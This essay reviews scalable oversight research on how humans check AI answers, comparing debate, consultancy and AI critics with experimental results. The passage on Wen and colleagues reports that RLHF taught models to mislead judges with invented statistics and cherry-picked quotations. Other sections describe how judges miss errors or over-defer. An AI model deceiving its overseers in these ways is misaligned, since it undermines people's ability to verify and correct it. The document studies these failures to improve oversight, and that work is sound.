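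Another objection is that removing the reviewer could leave people with no one to appeal to. Someone whom an algorithm wrongly refuses benefits may be better off with an official who overturns 3% of its decisions than with nobody. Green replies that full automation isn't the only alternative, because a government can decide not to use the algorithm. The experiments can't settle this disagreement because they measure how well people check an AI that is already in use. The legitimising effect concerns whether a government would have adopted the AI without the promise of human checks, and nobody has counted how many systems were adopted only because of that promise.

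The demand for evidence is easier to meet. Before launching a system, an agency could plant 50 realistic errors among its recommendations and publish how many its staff caught. If they caught 30, the public would know that staff would miss between about a quarter and a half of such errors, and could decide whether that was acceptable.

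## What this means for scalable oversight protocols

Radiologists, moderators and programmers can usually do the work they review. Scalable oversight has to succeed even when the reviewer, whom researchers call the judge, can't do the work. Its protocols try to turn a question that is too hard for the judge into one the judge can answer, and they differ mainly in what they give the judge.

| Protocol | What the judge receives | What the judge has to check |
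|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | The AI's answer, perhaps with its reasoning | The answer, against any sources the judge has |
| Consultancy | One AI's argument for an answer, and a chance to ask it questions | The argument, including what it leaves out |
| Debate | Two AIs' arguments for opposing answers, often with verified quotations | Which side's claims the quotations support |
| AI critic | The AI's answer and a list of possible flaws | Whether each flaw is real, and whether the list is complete |

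A quotation counts as verified once a program confirms that it appears in the source, but the judge must still decide whether it supports the claim. Under any of these protocols, a judge can skip that step and pick whichever text sounds most convincing.

### When a model learns from approvals

A judge's mistakes matter more in AI training than in ordinary review, because the model learns from them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically train a second model to predict which answers people will approve, then train the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people approve wrong answers that seem plausible, the main model can learn to give them.

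Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two models that are tiny by current standards. In one task, 35 people with experience of reading and answering questions had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, which they could see. In the other, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on tests they wrote. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

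| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, trained to pass the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed after training, but their errors became harder to catch. The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with invented statistics or selected fragments of the passage. Its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. People didn't become lazier, since they still used the full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540).

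People had the raw evidence in both tasks, but they had little time to read the passages. These averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, so finishing one in three minutes would require reading more than 1,200 words a minute. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would do with an hour. It also doesn't show that all reinforcement learning has this effect, because models that Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

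### Working with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied judges who knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned a chatbot, and answered again. They weren't allowed to use the web. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. (The methods section describes the chatbot as GPT-3.5, although other parts of the paper mention GPT-4.)

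Half the participants could also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, before they questioned it.

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Participants before using the chatbot | 55% |
| After questioning it | 69% |
| After seeing both arguments and questioning it | 73% |
| The chatbot alone | 75% |

The difference between 69% and 73% could be due to chance. On the questions the chatbot got wrong, people who saw both arguments did significantly better, but Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

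Each participant faced one question that the chatbot had gotten wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the chatbot supported the right answer this time. In 40, or about one in five of all 192, the participant caught the error through questioning, either by getting the chatbot to contradict itself or by working out the answer from different lines of questions. A more capable model would probably contradict itself less, which would make this questioning less useful.

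The second study let 106 freelancers look for outside evidence. Each saw GPT-4's answers to 48 similar questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers were right 74% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up, and that half was right 73% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would help a non-expert.

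In the study by Recchia and colleagues, online research made people more confident even in wrong answers. This can sometimes happen to a careful researcher. Suppose a wrong answer rests on ten claims, nine of them true, and someone checks three at random. There is a 70% chance that all three are true, and they should then become a little more confident. The other 30% of the time, they find the false claim and should become much less confident. Someone who weighs evidence correctly will therefore lose confidence in wrong answers on average, measured in log-odds (the scale the study used), but the study's participants gained confidence.

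Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the first 67 participants to spend any spare time verifying claims in the AI's answer. But the other 39, who had no such instruction and earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, also became more confident in wrong answers.

### The score from simply deferring

These results suggest that the judges in any protocol should at least do better than people who accept every answer. But judges can meet that standard without checking the AI's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and an AI is right on 70% of all questions, including 70% of those the person knows. If the person answers what they know and defers to the AI on the rest, they will be right 79% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) without examining any of the AI's answers. If the AI is instead right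 on every question the person knows, but its overall accuracy is still 70%, the person will do no better than someone who accepts every answer.

Recchia and colleagues argue that this strategy explains some of the gain in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, based on the length of people's conversations with the model. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Quick, successful deference would produce this pattern, but so would harder questions leading to longer conversations, so it doesn't establish which strategy people used. On questions about long texts, the number of messages made no difference, and simple deference is a less convincing explanation of the gain there.

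### Debate supplies missing evidence

Debate has produced better results, mostly when the judge starts without the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, most of them university debaters, argue about science-fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters per turn, so the judge saw at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, in which a single person argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. When GPT-4 argued instead, there was no difference between debate and consultancy.

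Stronger AI debaters did better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and found that human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89%. The questions weren't identical, but debate judges who saw only arguments and excerpts seem to have done nearly as well as people who could read the stories.

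Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated best. With AI judges, this made debate more accurate but consultancy less accurate. Greater persuasiveness helped the debater with the correct answer more than the one with the wrong one. This supports the central hope behind debate, that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

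However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recount in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can also see the passage. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on mathematics, coding and logic, where there was often no hidden text, and found smaller gains. The good results on stories may therefore come mainly from debaters finding the relevant passages. That would be very useful when a source is too long to read, but it wouldn't show that debate makes judges check evidence they already have.

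Newer experiments with people have had encouraging but less dramatic results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Among people with mainstream views who remained wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, using Claude Opus 4.5 for the debaters. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

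The rise with debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The judges also started below 50%, so guessing again would probably have raised their accuracy. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, which gives a plausible range of roughly 47% to 68% for the final figure. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each, and their judges didn't have the verified quotations that Khan and colleagues' judges had. The topics and judges differed too, so we can't tell from the gap between 58% and 88% how much quotations help.

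Combining several people's judgments worked better. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence after the debate, groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not help.

### A critic's list of flaws

OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs in code. A short list of bugs is quicker to read than a debate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), CriticGPT caught far more inserted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. Access to the code wasn't enough for the contractors, who had programming experience but sometimes lacked the specialised knowledge a task required.

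A judge who uses a critic has to reject invented flaws and look for flaws the critic missed. Jain and colleagues note that people working with CriticGPT did no better than the AI alone. People may still be useful for vetoing bad criticisms, but this result gives no reason to expect them to find flaws the critic missed.

A critic can also lead the judge to check less. Elasky and colleagues had AI judges assess stronger models' solutions to coding and logic problems. The judges could always see the problem and the solution. Reviews of the transcripts recorded how often judges who reached a correct verdict had verified the solution for themselves:

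| Model that solved the problem, and judge | Verified with only the solver's arguments | Verified when a critic also took part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, adding the critic reduced approvals of wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the last two, it didn't improve the judges' verdicts. Those judges often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Their critics were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so checking more might not have helped. Five pairs of models are too few to separate these causes, and people may behave differently. But the developers who started from ChatGPT's code reviews also seem to have searched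 less on their own.

The critic's opening message provided almost all of the benefit. Further rounds of argument rarely changed a verdict, so a protocol for human judges could probably use one good critique and leave them more time to check it.

### Who selects the evidence

When an AI chooses the evidence for its own answer, the evidence can be genuine and still be no help to the judge. Suppose a long document contains seven passages that support the true answer and three that seem to support a false one. An AI arguing for the true answer quotes three of the seven, while an AI arguing for the false answer quotes the three misleading passages. The judge sees three real quotations in either case, and if both sets look equally strong, the judge can't use them to work out which answer is true.

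Michael and colleagues found this weakness in practice. In 52% of the judges' errors in consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. They expect this to get worse as consultants become more skilled. Giving the judge the full source doesn't always solve the problem. Wen and colleagues' participants had the passage, but selected fragments still made wrong answers hard to reject.

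Debate gives an opposing debater a reason to find the missing evidence. In the windmill example, an opponent could quote the part about good sites, and the judge would see that the first quotation was misleading. This works only if the opponent finds the right passage. In 46% of the judges' errors in human debates, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. Better debaters should miss less, but two copies of the same model may overlook the same things.

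Protocols could easily let the judge expand any quotation to see the text around it, but this wouldn't reveal contrary evidence fifty pages away. To find that, judges need their own way to search the source, or a critic from a different developer that is rewarded for finding omissions. Reading passages at random is a poor substitute. If one passage in 100 is decisive, a judge who reads five has a 5% chance of finding it.

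### Whether the judge sees the answer first

A debate can hide which answer the AI favours, because the two debaters defend opposite answers. This avoids the problem Jain and colleagues found with visible verdicts. Recchia and colleagues point out that in real oversight, the judge will often know or guess the AI's position anyway. For example, a judge deciding whether a model is telling the truth when it says it shares its developers' goals already knows what the model has said.

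Their first study suggests how much this matters. If all you know about a model is that it is right 75% of the time, its answer should multiply your odds on that answer by three (75 / 25). In terms of odds, people who only questioned the chatbot moved towards its answer by a factor of about five on average, while people who also saw both arguments moved by a factor of about three. The benchmark of three is imperfect because participants didn't know the chatbot's exact accuracy and the conversation gave them other information.

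People who saw both arguments ended with less accurate probabilities overall, because they were less confident in a model that was usually right. That may be acceptable if missing an error is much worse than doubting a correct answer.

The judge could also research the question before seeing the AI's answer. In the second study, Recchia and colleagues had a separate group of ten people do the research without any AI, and they were right 73% of the time. If their errors were independent of GPT-4's, the two would agree on about 62% of questions and be right on 89% of those. On the other 38%, GPT-4 would be right only about half the time, so those are the questions to send to an expert. Real errors overlap more, since some questions are hard for everyone. But the freelancers who read GPT-4's answer first did the same amount of research and were only slightly more accurate than GPT-4 itself.

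On some tasks, such as writing a 10,000-line program, a judge can't produce an independent answer to compare with the AI's. They could still write down in advance what a correct program must do, or which findings would change their mind.

### Whether anyone measures checking

Most debate experiments report accuracy, which doesn't show whether a judge compared claims with quotations or preferred the better writer. Michael and colleagues came closer to showing this by examining each mistake. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could answer the judge's latest reasoning.

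The cost-benefit account doesn't easily explain this haste. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. For a judge whose confidence matches their accuracy, going from 80% to 90% sure raises the expected score by about 0.25, five times the penalty for an extra round. Perhaps the judges underestimated how much they had left to learn, or just wanted to finish.

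Judge accuracy in debate experiments also can't be applied directly to real oversight, because the experimenters made each side correct half the time. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a judge who hears a debate is right 84% of the time, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Replacing the AI's answers with the judge's would lower accuracy from 95% to 84%. But the judge's opinion is still useful, because out of 1,000 answers, the judge would approve 806, of which 99% are correct. The 194 rejections would include 42 of the AI's 50 errors, along with 152 correct answers, so here too a rejection should lead to a second look.

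Those numbers assume that the judge stays as alert when only one answer in 20 is wrong. Research on rare targets gives reason to doubt this, so developers would need to test judges at realistic error rates, for instance by seeding errors. They could also record whether judges open the context of a quotation, run the code or look up a disputed fact. Those records wouldn't be enough on their own, because the students in Wen and colleagues' experiment ran slightly more tests on the later programs and still approved more of the wrong ones.

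### When the evidence is too long or technical

A human judge who can't read or understand a whole source needs smaller checks that together settle the question. Most mathematical work on debate assumes that the human does these checks correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the human does the check incorrectly, and the user of the protocol has to supply both rates.

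Suppose a check passes a false claim 20% of the time even when done properly, and the checker makes a mistake 10% of the time. A false claim then passes one check at most 30% of the time, and three independent checks at most 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if the checker misunderstands a technical term, the same misunderstanding may spoil all three checks, and up to 10% of false claims could get through for that reason alone. Splitting a task into parts therefore helps most when the parts need different knowledge or different people check them.

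Some checks don't require a person to read the evidence. A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof, so the person only has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted proved. Unlike a test of code, a proof covers every case.

For most research, no such program exists, and the necessary evidence may not be available either. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A reviewer could usually read the code, but often couldn't confirm that it had produced the reported result.

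An AI could explain the technical parts to the judge, but then the judge depends on another AI's account. More of the decision rests on the evidence if a critic instead points to one line of code, or to one experiment the judge can repeat. When nobody can find a step the judge can check, the judge doesn't know which answer is right, and a protocol that forces a choice between two answers will hide this.

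### Do results on crowdworkers apply to experts?

Few of the judges in these experiments were experts in the subject they judged. Carro and colleagues recruited people from an online research platform, and Khan and colleagues kept 21 of 30 annotators after training and testing them. Wen and colleagues' students, who were still at university, were the closest to experts. An AI developer could hire specialists, pay them for days of work and train them on past mistakes, so these experiments may underestimate what a serious oversight programme could do.

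Individual performance can vary widely. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, ten people worked without AI. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points without AI, but only 4 to 6 points with GPT-4's answers, where the average score was close to GPT-4's own 75%. The AI may have helped the weakest participants while holding back the strongest. The group without AI was too small to establish this, and its members weren't randomly assigned, but the results are a good reason to test judges individually, with and without AI, before giving them a protocol designed for the average person.

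Expertise only partly protected radiologists from an AI's wrong suggestions. When an AI is more capable than any specialist, a specialist overseeing it is in a similar position to a layperson judging a question about surgery. Experiments with non-experts are a reasonable way to study this kind of oversight, provided the judges are as careful and motivated as real overseers would be.

Experts also bring knowledge that the AI lacks, which can make a protocol look better than it is. A surgeon who judges a debate about surgery may ignore both debaters and answer from memory. To test the protocol itself, researchers would have to give experts questions just beyond their knowledge, with answers that other specialists have already established, and compare their scores with and without the debate on cases where the AI is wrong.
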